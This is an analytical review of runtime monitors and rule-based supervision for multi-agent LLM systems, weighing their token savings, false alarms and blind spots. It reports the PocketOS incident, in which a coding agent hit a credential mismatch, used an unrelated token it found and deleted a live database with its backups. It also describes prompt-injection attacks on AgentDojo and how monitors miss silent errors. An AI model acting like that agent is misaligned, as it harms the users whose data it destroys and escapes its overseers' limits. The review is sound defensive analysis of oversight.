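The text probably describes the software's handling of finished reports better than the algorithm does, because Lin and colleagues' log of a real run records the rewriting of a sub-agent's report as a separate type of supervision. It is harder to say which better describes how the software handles loops. A monitor that compares only the calls catches an agent paging through a long website, which is one of the paper's examples of waste, but it also catches one that is properly collecting every row of a table. The stricter definition would not catch either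 agent until the eighth step.

### What the supervisor reads and what it can do

Once a check applies, the software builds a context for the supervising model. Lin and colleagues define it as W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S). N is the worker's name, Q_g is the whole team's goal, and Q_l is the worker's own sub-task. T_l is the local trace, a list of the worker's recent actions with summaries of the results, and S summarises the latest step. When the check is for inefficiency, the model also receives T_g, the global trace of all the agents' interactions, so it can detect, for instance, that another agent has already found what this one is looking for.

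The model then picks one of four interventions. It can approve the step, which changes nothing. It can provide guidance, a short hint that the software adds to the end of the result. It can correct the observation, which replaces the result with new text. Or it can run a verification, which sends a question to a separate agent that looks for outside evidence or debugs the problem. Each kind of trigger allows only some of these interventions.

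| Trigger | Allowed interventions | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Finished report | Correct observation | The report, the manager's request and the overall goal |
| Explicit error | Provide guidance, correct observation, run verification | The standard context |
| Inefficiency | Approve, provide guidance | The standard context and the global trace |
| Overlong result | Correct observation | The result alone |

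After an error, the model cannot choose approval. It has to identify the error, examine what the worker was trying to do, settle on the single most likely cause and choose a remedy. It usually chooses guidance when the worker's reasoning was at fault. It chooses a correction when an earlier result misled the worker, and verification when it lacks the information to decide.

The instructions for inefficiency are more cautious. They say that the trigger calls for a review but doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. The model must compare the cost of letting the worker finish in its present, possibly clumsy way with the cost of interrupting it and starting again on a better path. If finishing would cost less and the worker is making progress, the model must approve. It should provide guidance only if the worker is truly stuck, or if starting again would cost far less and the worker is nowhere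 near finishing. In the paper's example, an agent on page 10 of 13 should carry on, even though a search would have been quicker at the start.

This is a sensible way to think about interruptions, and many human managers could use it. But the model has to estimate both costs from a summary of the run, without token or time figures. It also has to estimate how much work is left, which is easy when a page shows "10 of 13" and much harder when a search might succeed on the next attempt or never.

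Lin and colleagues allow at most two pieces of guidance per sub-task. Without a limit, a supervisor and an unresponsive worker could exchange hints and failures indefinitely. The limit keeps the cost down but doesn't solve the worker's problem. After the second hint fails, the worker may keep looping, because the supervisor has no power to stop it, replace it or reassign the task. A manager agent could do those things, but in this design the supervisor doesn't report the failure to one.

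Lin and colleagues emphasise that a supervisor needs a broader view than any single worker, but the model that shortens overlong results is given no information about the task. Its instructions forbid it to guess the task. It must keep anything that could be useful for any purpose, and must treat losing a key detail as worse than compressing too little. This prevents the model from discarding facts that don't fit its idea of the answer, but it also means the model can't recognise a page about the wrong company or year as useless.

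### Errors that raise no alarm

All four checks look at the form of a step: a marker, an error flag, a count or a length. None of them would catch a false statement of forty words. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind of silent failure. Users complained that Anthropic's research system missed readily available information, and the developers could not tell whether the cause lay in the queries, the choice of sources or the tools. They found the cause only after adding tracing, which records in detail what each agent did.

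The best evidence on how often warning signs are missing comes from a different system. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded 165 runs on GAIA by a team of three agents and computed lightweight warning signals during each run. Of the 67 runs that failed, 11 gave no warning. A run can also end normally with the wrong answer. When Li and colleagues had a model compare 30 of the finished answers with GAIA's reference answers, only 12 were correct. They used low-cost model settings, so a current team should do better.

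One of their examples concerns a restaurant in New Mexico. Every search and page visit returned "ok" and the run ended with a clean final answer, but almost nothing in the collected evidence supported that answer. The published outline shows about five actions before the end, with no tool errors and no call repeated five times. Under SupervisorAgent's GAIA settings, only an overlong page would have brought in the supervising model during the search, and the model would have shortened the page without access to the question. The handover check could run if the answer arrived as a sub-agent's report, but the model would then write a clean answer from the report, with no option to order a verification.

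Monitors can also miss loops. In another of Li and colleagues' runs, an agent looking for a poem by Audre Lorde ran the same search twice, opened one page twice, opened a second page twice and then returned to the first. The run would have ended after these seven actions, before SupervisorAgent's eighth-step check, and a rule requiring five identical calls in a row would not have caught the loop either. Li and colleagues' system caught it because its loop warning detects repeated actions without that requirement. The system also has a separate signal for steps that add no new sources or facts, which is probably the better idea, since repetition matters only when it stops producing anything new.

 

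A warning also doesn't prove that a run has failed. Li and colleagues counted 83 runs with at least one warning, and 27 of these still produced an answer that the system marked as usable. In one run about American standards for ice cream, the execution agent failed three times in a row, but the evidence supported most of the final answer. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using warnings to prompt an intervention rather than to stop a run automatically. SupervisorAgent follows this approach for inefficiency, where the supervisor can give approval. It is stricter about errors, where the supervisor must act even if the worker was about to recover.

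How often the trigger applies also depends on the worker's model. Lin and colleagues found that the error check applied much more often with the open model Qwen3-235B than with GPT-4.1, because Qwen's tool calls were often malformed. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, and Lin and colleagues warn that the checks may miss their subtler errors of logic. This is a serious limitation for a design from 2025, because as models improve, the errors that ordinary code can recognise become rarer and a larger share of the remaining errors resemble the wrong quarter in the data agent's table.

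### Corrections that replace the evidence

Correcting an observation is the riskiest of the four interventions because the worker then sees only the supervisor's version. Guidance leaves the original result in place, so a worker that receives a bad hint can still compare it with the evidence. If the supervisor changes a correct 4% to 14%, the data agent has no reason to doubt the new figure and passes it on to the drafting agent and the analyst.

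The same idea appears in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), where written rules can withhold a result from the worker. Such a rule can wrongly suppress a result but can't invent one, whereas a language model can do both. Keeping the original in a file that the worker can open would reduce the danger and add little reading, since the worker would read the full text only when it had a reason to.

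Shortening a result can do harm even when it keeps every fact. Lin and colleagues found that apparent noise, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that the text has been cut off, is useful to agents that choose each action after reading the last result. Suppose a page of sales figures begins with "rows 1–50 of 340". If the supervisor removes that line, the data agent may add up the fifty correct figures and report the sum as the quarter's total, leaving out the other 290 rows.

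The instructions for shortening include some protection against this. The model must keep headings, lists and the order of sections, and copy opening lines, such as the page's address and the agent's position on it, word for word. In web pages it removes scripts, styling and similar code but keeps links, image descriptions and all the visible text. An ordinary program could do much of that work, deleting scripts and styling in a fraction of a second with no risk of making up a sentence. It would make sense to run such a program first and use the model only if the page is still too long.

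That would help most with extremely long results. In OAgents, a framework built on Smolagent, single results sometimes exceeded 200,000 characters, more than 66 times the limit that triggers shortening. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor may omit or invent details when it compresses such long texts. They argue that keeping the worker's context from overflowing generally outweighs this loss, citing overall token use and success rates. Those figures are relevant, but they don't show how many answers failed because a detail was lost. Measuring that would require comparing the shortened texts with the originals on the failed tasks.

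### The dog-harness case

Lin and colleagues illustrate the monitor with one of GAIA's hardest questions. The task is to look at a picture of dogs wearing harnesses and name the meat that appears in a story the harness maker added to its website on December 8, 2022.

Without the supervisor, the team looked for the story at a company called RC Pets. The first search agent paged down ten times and gave up. A second turned to archived versions of the website, paged down seven more times and then tried other sources. A third ran eight web searches, mainly for social media posts. The team finally answered that it could not determine the meat.

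With the supervisor, the team looked at the website of another company, Ruffwear. A search agent began paging through the company's 82-page blog, and the supervisor told it to search for the date instead. At a second inefficiency check, the supervisor approved what the agent was doing. The agent found the story with the answer, which was bacon, and the supervisor cut the agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438 before the manager agent read it.

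The guidance was good because paging through 82 pages is a poor way to find a post with a known date, and the comparison of effort in the supervisor's instructions gives the right result here. The shortened report was also good because it kept the story's address and the sentence that mentions bacon, so the manager agent could check the answer.

But the two runs differ in more than supervision. The supervisor's first recorded hint already names Ruffwear, so by then the worker was on that company's site. The other team could not have found a Ruffwear story on the RC Pets site, however efficiently it searched. None of the interventions Lin and colleagues describe corrects the brand. They also list eight extractions from long results without giving the contents, and one of these might have helped the team identify the harness. But the model is at least as likely to have read the picture differently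 the second time, since language models often give different answers to the same question.

If SupervisorAgent had been monitoring the RC Pets team, it would probably have suggested searching by date at the fifth or eighth step. The search would have found nothing, the agent would have reported this in a short message, and the team would have failed sooner and with less computation. To rescue the run, the supervisor would have had to question the brand and compare it with the picture. Verification is the obvious intervention for that, but the rules allow it only after an explicit error, and naming the wrong company doesn't produce one.

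A fairer comparison would save the state of a run just after the team has settled on a brand, then continue it many times with the supervisor and many times without it. The case shows that the supervisor can give sensible advice about searching, but it is weak evidence that the advice caused the run to succeed.

### The monitor in AWorld

Lin and colleagues also added SupervisorAgent to AWorld, a framework in which an execution agent does the main reasoning and uses the tools. AWorld already has its own supervisor, the Guard Agent, which checks facts at important steps. SupervisorAgent can intervene in more ways, such as giving hints about inefficient behaviour and shortening long results.

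SupervisorAgent can order a verification only after an explicit error. The Guard Agent has a narrower job, but it checks facts at important steps without needing an error flag, so it might catch the second-quarter figures before they reach the drafting agent. Lin and colleagues describe SupervisorAgent as complementing the Guard Agent's focus on accuracy, which suggests running both, though a second supervisor would use more tokens.

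Developers could also let workers call the supervisor when they are in doubt. A worker can notice that two sources disagree or that a number seems implausible, which rules about length or repetition would miss. But a worker that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to call. The data agent with the second-quarter figures, for example, treats its table as the right one. Calls from workers could therefore add to the automatic checks but not replace them.

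## Supervision rules that run without a language model

A supervisor runs without a language model if ordinary code or a statistical rule decides whether to allow, stop or flag a step. A language model may have helped write the rules beforehand, and the worker is usually a language model too, but no language model judges the step as it happens. SupervisorAgent's trigger doesn't qualify, because it only chooses which steps a language model then judges.

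Such rules can act before the run starts, just before a tool call, after a step, or once many steps have gone badly.

### Contracts at the tool call

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks each tool call before it runs. Its rules are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests. Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool, and Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 is true when the refund is at most $42. Other predicates check whether a file is in an allowed folder, whether the caller has a permission, or how often the agent has used a tool.

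A contract combines predicates into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. In the paper's example, an agent may give refunds only after an approval, and none above $42. The assumption is always true, and the guarantee looks like this in symbols:

(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∧ G(Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42)

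U means "until" and G means "always", so the formula means that the agent cannot issue a refund until there is an approval, and every refund must be at most $42. Suppose the agent has its approval and proposes a refund of $50. The software evaluates the predicates, finds that the amount exceeds the limit, and blocks the call, because nothing the agent does later could repair the breach. It then tells the agent which contract it broke and, where possible, what to do instead. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer one or refer it to a person.

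As worded, this contract permits any number of $42 refunds after a single approval, unless someone adds a limit on the count. It also requires an approval in every session, so a session in which the customer only asks a question would count as a failure. Adding "or no refund ever happens" fixes the second problem.

The main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The company's procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

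| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure written into the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

A completion rate of 24% suggests that the judge was poor, and a better model with clearer instructions would probably narrow the gap. ContrAgent's advantage in consistency will probably last longer. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the prompted procedure's rate fell from 94% to 45%.

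ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs by 23 models, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. It caught only 54.7% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in live use. Correcting the most influential predicate would have raised the overall rate by just 0.3 percentage points, so most misses came from gaps in the contracts rather than misread events.

Contracts can also limit prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the contracts blocked an action if its target came from a tool result, was not named by the user, and was not on the task's list of legitimate targets. In replayed GPT-4o runs, this cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A trained classifier cut successful attacks further,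 to 7.95%, but reduced task completion to 41.9%. ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call, and the classifier took about 50. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which are not available for real work.

### Thresholds and verdicts

A rule can also check the result of a step instead of the request. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write code to process tables of data. After each agent finishes, a monitor compares a few measurements with fixed thresholds and issues one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry.

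| Measurement | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | None |
| Increase in missing values | 20 percentage points | None |
| Rewrites of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Running time | 60 s | 300 s |
| Share of budget spent | 80% | 100% |

In one run, an agent had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files without column headings. Its code treated the first row of data as headings and then merged the files wrongly, which multiplied the number of rows by 260. The code raised no error and the table looked normal. The monitor flagged the growth in a trial on 100 rows, and the planning agent had the merge rewritten correctly. SupervisorAgent's trigger would miss this sort of failure. Counting rows takes almost no computation, and monitoring took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task, out of a total of 16 to 37 seconds.

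The complete system solved 44.8% of the 105 tasks in KramaBench, a benchmark of scientific data work. The best single-agent baseline solved 22.1%, and the best rival system solved 52.2%. The monitor's contribution is unknown because Khurana tested the system without its critique and code-revision stages but not without the monitor. The paper also doesn't report the monitor's false-alarm rate.

Using the same thresholds for every step seems likely to cause false alarms. If the data agent in the client report adds up 340 rows of sales to get a quarterly total, the number of rows falls by 99.7%. The table classes that drop as critical, although the agent has done what it should. Khurana's planner also records whether each step should return more rows, fewer or the same number, which is a better standard to check against. Neither check would detect figures from the wrong quarter, because they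 fill just as many rows.

### Rules learned from past runs

Khurana set the thresholds by hand, using 30 trial tasks. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn the rules from finished runs they labelled as successes or failures. They start with 5,356 simple conditions, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". A search program combines these into rules that should apply rarely in successful runs and persistently in failing ones. The monitor fires at a step if any rule applies.

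The software decides when to stop a run by keeping a score across steps, like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the run is failing. In the experiment, the software multiplied the score by about 1.065 at each step where the monitor fired and by about 0.768 at each step where it did not. It stopped the run when the score reached 100. Reaching 100 takes 73 steps even if the monitor fires at every step, and the score grows over time only if the monitor fires at more than about 81% of steps.

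The bet gives a limit on false alarms. A gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. The multipliers make the bet unfavourable whenever the monitor's expected firing rate stays below a chosen reference rate. If all but a share ε₀ of successful runs stay below that rate, then

P(stopping a successful run) ≤ ε₀ + α,

where 1/α is the score that stops the run. With a stopping score of 100 and ε₀ at 10%, the limit is 11%.

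The limit on missed failures has the same form, ε₁ + e₁. Here ε₁ is the share of failing runs in which the monitor fires too rarely, and e₁ is the chance that, in the other failing runs, the score hasn't reached 100 by a given step. If the monitor fires often enough, e₁ shrinks exponentially as the run goes on. Chen and colleagues set ε₁ at 60%, so they accepted that the monitor might miss most failures.

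These simple limits apply to a rule that is already fixed. Learning the rule from data adds further terms, which are large here because the training data had only 34 successful runs. For that sample, the paper's simplified formula cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 36% at 95% confidence, even if the learning is perfectly stable. The proofs are computer-checked, but they assume that future runs resemble past ones, which may not be true after a team changes its model.

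Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, with the small model Ministral 3 8B. In 120 test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failures and 3 of the 22 successes, a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. This saved 34.46% of the tokens but reduced the number of solved tasks from 22 to 19. The success rate was 18.33% across all runs and 21.59% among those the monitor didn't stop. Stopping 32 runs at random would have hit about six successes, so the monitor did better than chance, though with such small numbers the difference may be due to luck. The researchers compared the monitor only with letting every run finish, and a plain step limit might have done as well.

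One false alarm concerned file permissions in the web framework Django. The agent changed the setting at step 19 and kept testing and reading until the monitor stopped it at step 73. One of the two rules still active at that point requires fewer than two repeated actions in the first 50 steps, so it treats a lack of repetition as a sign of failure. The rule is easy to read, but it is hard to see why a lack of repetition should indicate failure.

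### Limits on each worker's tools

The simplest rule limits which tools a worker can use before it starts. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which code filters the list of tools by role. In strict mode, a worker that searches the literature cannot use the expensive software that simulates how molecules bind to proteins. A permissive mode for debugging gives every worker all the tools. The system also pauses at important decisions so that a scientist can approve the result, correct a parameter or go back to an earlier state.

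Mozi did better than Biomni, another biomedical agent, on PharmaBench, a set of 88 tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification questions right and Biomni got 20. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, Mozi led by only 25 to 23. Cao and colleagues did not test the tool filter separately, so these scores are weak evidence about its effect. Filtering a list of tools should cause no noticeable delay. Its effect on safety is easy to reason about if the missing tool is the only way to take a forbidden action, but a worker that can run general commands may have another way.

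### Asking a model only about risky steps

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for repairing failed runs, which combines rules with a language model. After a failure, a model diagnoses the cause and writes guidance for the next attempt. In 173 repeat runs, 71% of the agents were still following this guidance at the fifth tool call, but fewer than half were at the thirteenth.

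During the new attempt, code therefore checks for repeated calls, missing corrective actions and drift from the goal. To measure drift, it turns the goal and the current action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how different they are. The drift threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. Only in high-risk cases does a language model have to confirm the drift. If the problem is real, the software adds a correction to the tool's result or sends the agent a new message.

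Zhao and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with up to three new attempts at each of 123 tasks that Qwen3.7-max had failed. AgentTether repaired 69.11% of the tasks, compared with 43.09% for plain retrying. It also used 13% fewer tokens and took 15.6 minutes per task instead of 16.3.

Most of the gain came from the diagnosis, which repaired 60.16% without any checks during the run. The checks mattered most in banking tasks, where they rescued 13 tasks, lost 3, and added three minutes per task. These figures don't show whether asking a model to confirm high-risk drift works better than relying on the threshold. The method also requires a signal that the run has failed, which a client often can't provide, although a benchmark can.

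### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent was working on a staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

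A post on bubbles.town describes what happened. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete live volumes. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume.

The credentials were valid, so a rule that checked only whether the caller had permission would have allowed the request. ContrAgent's permission predicate would have allowed it too.

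| Rule | Could it have stopped the deletion? | What someone had to write down first |
|---|---|---|
| Contract at the tool call | Yes, if it recognised the request | The name of the deletion command, and who must approve it |
| Khurana's thresholds | No, they apply after the step | Nothing would have helped |
| Chen and colleagues' learned rules | No, they need at least 73 steps | Nothing would have helped |
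| Mozi's tool filter | Only if the agent also had no general way to send requests | A role without deletion tools or a command line |
| AgentTether | No, it checks a tool call after it has run | Nothing would have helped |
| Narrower token | Yes | That this token may change domains and nothing else |

A contract could have required a person's approval before any command containing "volumeDelete", Railway's name for the operation. But a coding agent usually works through a general command line, so the contract would have had to search the text of each command, and that search could have missed a request the agent had put in a script. A contract that restricted the agent to its own task's folders might have prevented it from finding the token.

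Limiting the token's powers is the stronger rule because it works however the agent sends the request. But it depends on someone knowing what the token can do, and on Railway offering tokens with narrower powers. Delaying all deletions requires the least foresight, because it protects against agents and careless people without anyone having to predict what they will do. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and widened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours.

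### Cheap, predictable and literal

The main weakness of these rules, as PocketOS shows, is that they cover only what someone has put into their vocabulary. But they are fast, they give the same verdict on the same events every time, and an agent can't change that verdict by arguing. A contract can also limit how many times agents pass a task on to one another, because delegation depth is one of ContrAgent's predicates.

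ContrAgent's results on τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, show how literally its contracts apply rules. The benchmark's policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that it otherwise passed, so there was no task that it completed without a violation in all four attempts. With that rule excluded, it met that standard on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains. The contracts counted the violations correctly, but someone still has to decide whether breaking this rule matters.

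These rules cannot catch harm that involves no suspicious tool call. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo, 82% made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others put the harmful content in its reply. Similarly, a contract for the client report could ensure that the partner approves the email, but it could not detect that the text presents a one-off sale as a trend.

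### What such rules can check in a person's work

Rules about files and events also apply to people when their work leaves the same records as an agent's. In the client report, a contract could block the email until the analyst's comments and the partner's approval have both arrived. It could also catch the two-second approval, because one of ContrAgent's predicates measures the time since an event. Khurana's checks for missing values or lost rows would work as well on the analyst's spreadsheet as on the data agent's.

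Like SupervisorAgent, these rules cannot measure how carefully the analyst studied the figures. If a rule required a comment of at least 200 words, the analyst could meet it without studying the figures carefully.

Thresholds set for agents also need changing before they are used on people. Under Khurana's 300-second limit, the analyst's three-hour task would be in a critical state for almost all of the afternoon. Learned rules suit people even less. Chen and colleagues trained their monitor on 180 runs, and an analyst who hands in two or three pieces a week would need well over a year to produce that many. By then the analyst would have gained experience and perhaps worked out what the monitor counts, so the early work would be a poor guide to the later work. At the false-alarm rate in their test, the monitor would also interrupt about one in seven good pieces of work. That is a nuisance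 with an agent, but it would give a person good reason to stop taking the alarms seriously.

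## Whether a runtime monitor saves tokens without losing tasks

A monitor can always save tokens by making its team give up sooner, so a saving means little unless we also know how many tasks the team solved. The monitor may also use tokens itself, and a comparison that leaves these out will overstate the saving.

### Measures and the break-even point

Task success is the share of tasks a system gets right, usually in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it gets right in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary task success. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, call pass@k an optimistic bound. A user who gets three different answers still has to work out which one is right.

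Net tokens are all the tokens a supervised system uses, including the supervisor's own. Tokens per solved task are the average tokens per task divided by the success rate, so tokens used in failed attempts count too. Delay is the extra time per task.

Let W₀ be the tokens the workers use per task without a supervisor, W₁ the tokens they use with one, and S the supervisor's own tokens. Supervision saves tokens only if

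W₀ − W₁ > S.

When the success rate also changes, from p₀ to p₁, tokens per solved task fall only if (W₁ + S)/p₁ < W₀/p₀. The learned monitor that Chen and colleagues tested on software bugs cut total tokens by 34% but tokens per solved task by only 24%, because it stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

### The main result on GAIA

Lin and colleagues ran the Smolagent team on 165 GAIA questions with and without SupervisorAgent, using GPT-4.1. This table shows the results for one attempt at each question.

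| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' tokens per task | 527.8K | 314.1K |
| Supervisor's tokens per task | 0 | 57.0K |
| Net tokens per task | 527.8K | 371.1K |
| Tasks solved | 84 (50.91%) | 84 (50.91%) |
| Net tokens per solved task | 1,037K | 729K |
| Time per task | 234 s | 321 s |

The supervisor used 57.0K tokens per task and saved the workers 213.7K, or about 3.7 tokens for each one it used. The net saving is 156.6K tokens per task, or 29.68%.

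Lin and colleagues put the supervisor's overhead at 15.45% of the tokens used by the unsupervised team, but this fits their figures only if it is a share of the supervised total (57.0K of 371.1K is 15.4%). As a share of the unsupervised team's tokens, the overhead in this test is 10.8%. They also report an average saving of 35.95% across their one-, two- and three-attempt results, but this leaves out the supervisor's tokens. With those included, the average saving is 24.25%.

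Saving tokens may not save money in the same proportion. Many of the tokens the workers saved were probably repeated history, which providers often discount. The supervisor, meanwhile, must write shortened versions of long pages, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones. Supervision would lose money if the supervisor's average token cost more than 3.7 times as much as the average token it saved. That is possible with heavy discounts for repeated text, so a team should compare bills as well as token counts.

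The supervisor also made the team 37% slower, adding an average of 87 seconds per task overall and 153 seconds on Level 3, the hardest questions. That delay would matter to a customer waiting for an answer, but hardly for a quarterly report due on Friday.

Lin and colleagues also argue that supervision makes costs more predictable, because the variance of token use on Level 2 fell by 63%. Variance is a squared quantity, so the standard deviation fell by about 39%, while average token use fell by 35%. The spread shrank only slightly more than the average, so a user who budgets in percentages would notice little difference.

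### How much could be chance

The totals were equal, but the results changed slightly at two of the three levels. The team solved 33 Level 1 questions both times, but went from 46 to 44 on Level 2 and from 5 to 7 on Level 3. Differences of this size are normal between two runs of the same system.

The pass@k results give a rough idea of how much scores normally vary between runs. Without the supervisor, the team solved 84 questions on the first attempt and 96 in at least one of the first two. The second attempt therefore solved 12 questions that the first had missed, and it probably missed about 12 that the first had solved. If two runs differ on 24 questions, and each difference is equally likely to favor either run, their totals will typically differ by about √24, or roughly five questions.

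Bjarnason and colleagues found similar noise in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. In a set of 165 questions, that variation would be about four to ten questions.

A comparison of 84 with 84 is therefore not enough to show that the two success rates are "statistically equivalent", as Lin and colleagues describe them. The supervisor's true effect could be several more or several fewer questions solved per run. A large loss is unlikely, though, because over three attempts the supervised team solved 104 questions at least once and the unsupervised team solved 102.

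The token figures are noisy too. Lin and colleagues report average tokens per task for one, two and three attempts. These averages don't grow with the number of attempts, so they are presumably running averages, which would let readers work out the figure for each attempt.

| Attempt | Without supervisor | With supervisor | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 528K | 371K | 30% |
| 2 | 407K | 408K | None |
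| 3 | 573K | 329K | 42% |

If this reading is right, the supervisor saved nothing in the second attempt, and the unsupervised team's token use varied by 166K between attempts, more than the headline saving. The average saving over all three attempts is 133K tokens, or 26%, with a standard error of about 72K. Roughly a quarter, with large uncertainty, would be a fairer summary than 29.68%.

### Which interventions save tokens

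Lin and colleagues also switched off the supervisor's abilities one at a time, a kind of test called an ablation.

| Version | Solved of 165 | Net tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 84 | 528K | 234 s |
| Full supervisor | 84 | 371K | 321 s |
| Without error correction | 79 | 354K | 281 s |
| Without guidance on inefficiency | 80 | 364K | 272 s |
| Without shortening of long results | 82 | 444K | 236 s |

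Shortening appears to provide about half the saving, which falls from 30% to 16% without it. This makes sense, since rereading long pages uses many tokens. Correction and guidance seem to save nothing overall, as the team used slightly fewer tokens without either of them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that correction and guidance are essential for solving tasks. Their evidence is a drop of five questions in one case and four in the other, which is about the normal difference between two runs. Correction and guidance may still be useful, but one run of each version is not enough to show it.

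The timings have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues attribute the delay to shortening, because without it the team was almost as fast as the unsupervised one. But removing correction saved 40 seconds and removing guidance saved 49, which together would also account for the whole delay, so either the parts interact or the timings are noisy.

The paper also includes an ablation on only 30 tasks, the ten at each level that used the most tokens. The full supervisor cut token use by 50%, from 1,447K to 721K per task, and the team solved 14 tasks instead of 12. Removing either correction or guidance from the supervisor brought the number solved back down to 12. Lin and colleagues call this a sharp decline, though the difference is only two tasks.

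Possible regression to the mean is another reason to distrust the 50% saving. Some tasks use many tokens every time, while others do so only because one run went badly. If Lin and colleagues picked the 30 tasks by their token use in the same unsupervised run that they then used for comparison, many of them would have used fewer tokens in a second run, with or without a supervisor. The figures look consistent with this, since every version of the supervisor saved between 41% and 51% on these tasks, whichever part was missing.

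If the figures for the 30 tasks come from the same runs as the full results, these tasks also account for 84% of the total saving. Token use on the other 135 fell by about 9% overall, but rose by 30% on the Level 1 tasks among them and by 38% on the Level 3 tasks. Either chance or a supervisor that helps only with runaway tasks would produce this pattern. Choosing the tasks that use the most tokens in one run and measuring the saving on another would distinguish the two explanations.

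### Other benchmarks and other models

Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent on five more benchmarks, using the smaller model Qwen3-32B for both the workers and the supervisor. GSM-hard and AIME contain math problems, HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks, and DROP contains questions about a paragraph. DROP is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

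| Benchmark | Score without | Score with | Tokens without | Tokens with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-hard | 74.33% | 75.50% | 11.59K | 10.55K | 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.00% | 36.67% | 59.14K | 47.95K | 19% |
| HumanEval | 92.07% | 92.68% | 40.91K | 31.19K | 24% |
| MBPP | 85.68% | 84.43% | 111.07K | 103.71K | 7% |
| DROP | 81.08 | 79.80 | 12.01K | 11.34K | 6% |

Token use fell on all five benchmarks, which is better evidence of a real saving than any single percentage. The savings are mostly smaller than on GAIA, probably because these tasks involve fewer long web pages. The scores don't clearly show better or worse work. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.67-point gain is a rise from 9 solved problems to 11, and the gain on HumanEval is one problem.

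The losses on MBPP and DROP are also small. Lin and colleagues suggest that the supervisor sometimes shortens text too much, which is plausible for DROP, where one missing number can make an answer wrong. On both benchmarks, a user would risk a point or so of accuracy to save 6% or 7% of the tokens. That seems a poor trade, especially since the same model without agents scored 80.09% on MBPP with 0.27K tokens per problem.

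Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on GAIA. They report token savings with both, but a smaller net saving with Qwen than with GPT-4.1, partly because Qwen's frequent errors triggered the supervisor more often. A weaker worker thus gives the supervisor more to correct, but the supervisor also uses more tokens.

### Teams that waste less

Lin and colleagues' comparison of unsupervised systems on GAIA suggests that the choice of team affects efficiency more than supervision does, although they describe supervision as a universal way to make multi-agent systems more efficient.

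| System | Solved of 165 | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAgent (one agent) | 66 | 120K | 301K |
| OAgents | 81 | 341K | 694K |
| Smolagent | 84 | 528K | 1,037K |
| Smolagent with SupervisorAgent | 84 | 371K | 729K |
| AWorld | 99 | 128K | 214K |

AWorld solved 15 more questions than supervised Smolagent with about a third of the tokens. Part of this advantage may come from AWorld's tools. Lin and colleagues note that powerful outside tools do some of the agents' work without adding to the token count, and they chose Smolagent because it depends less on such tools. That makes Smolagent convenient for studying a supervisor, but it also gives the supervisor an unusual amount of waste to remove.

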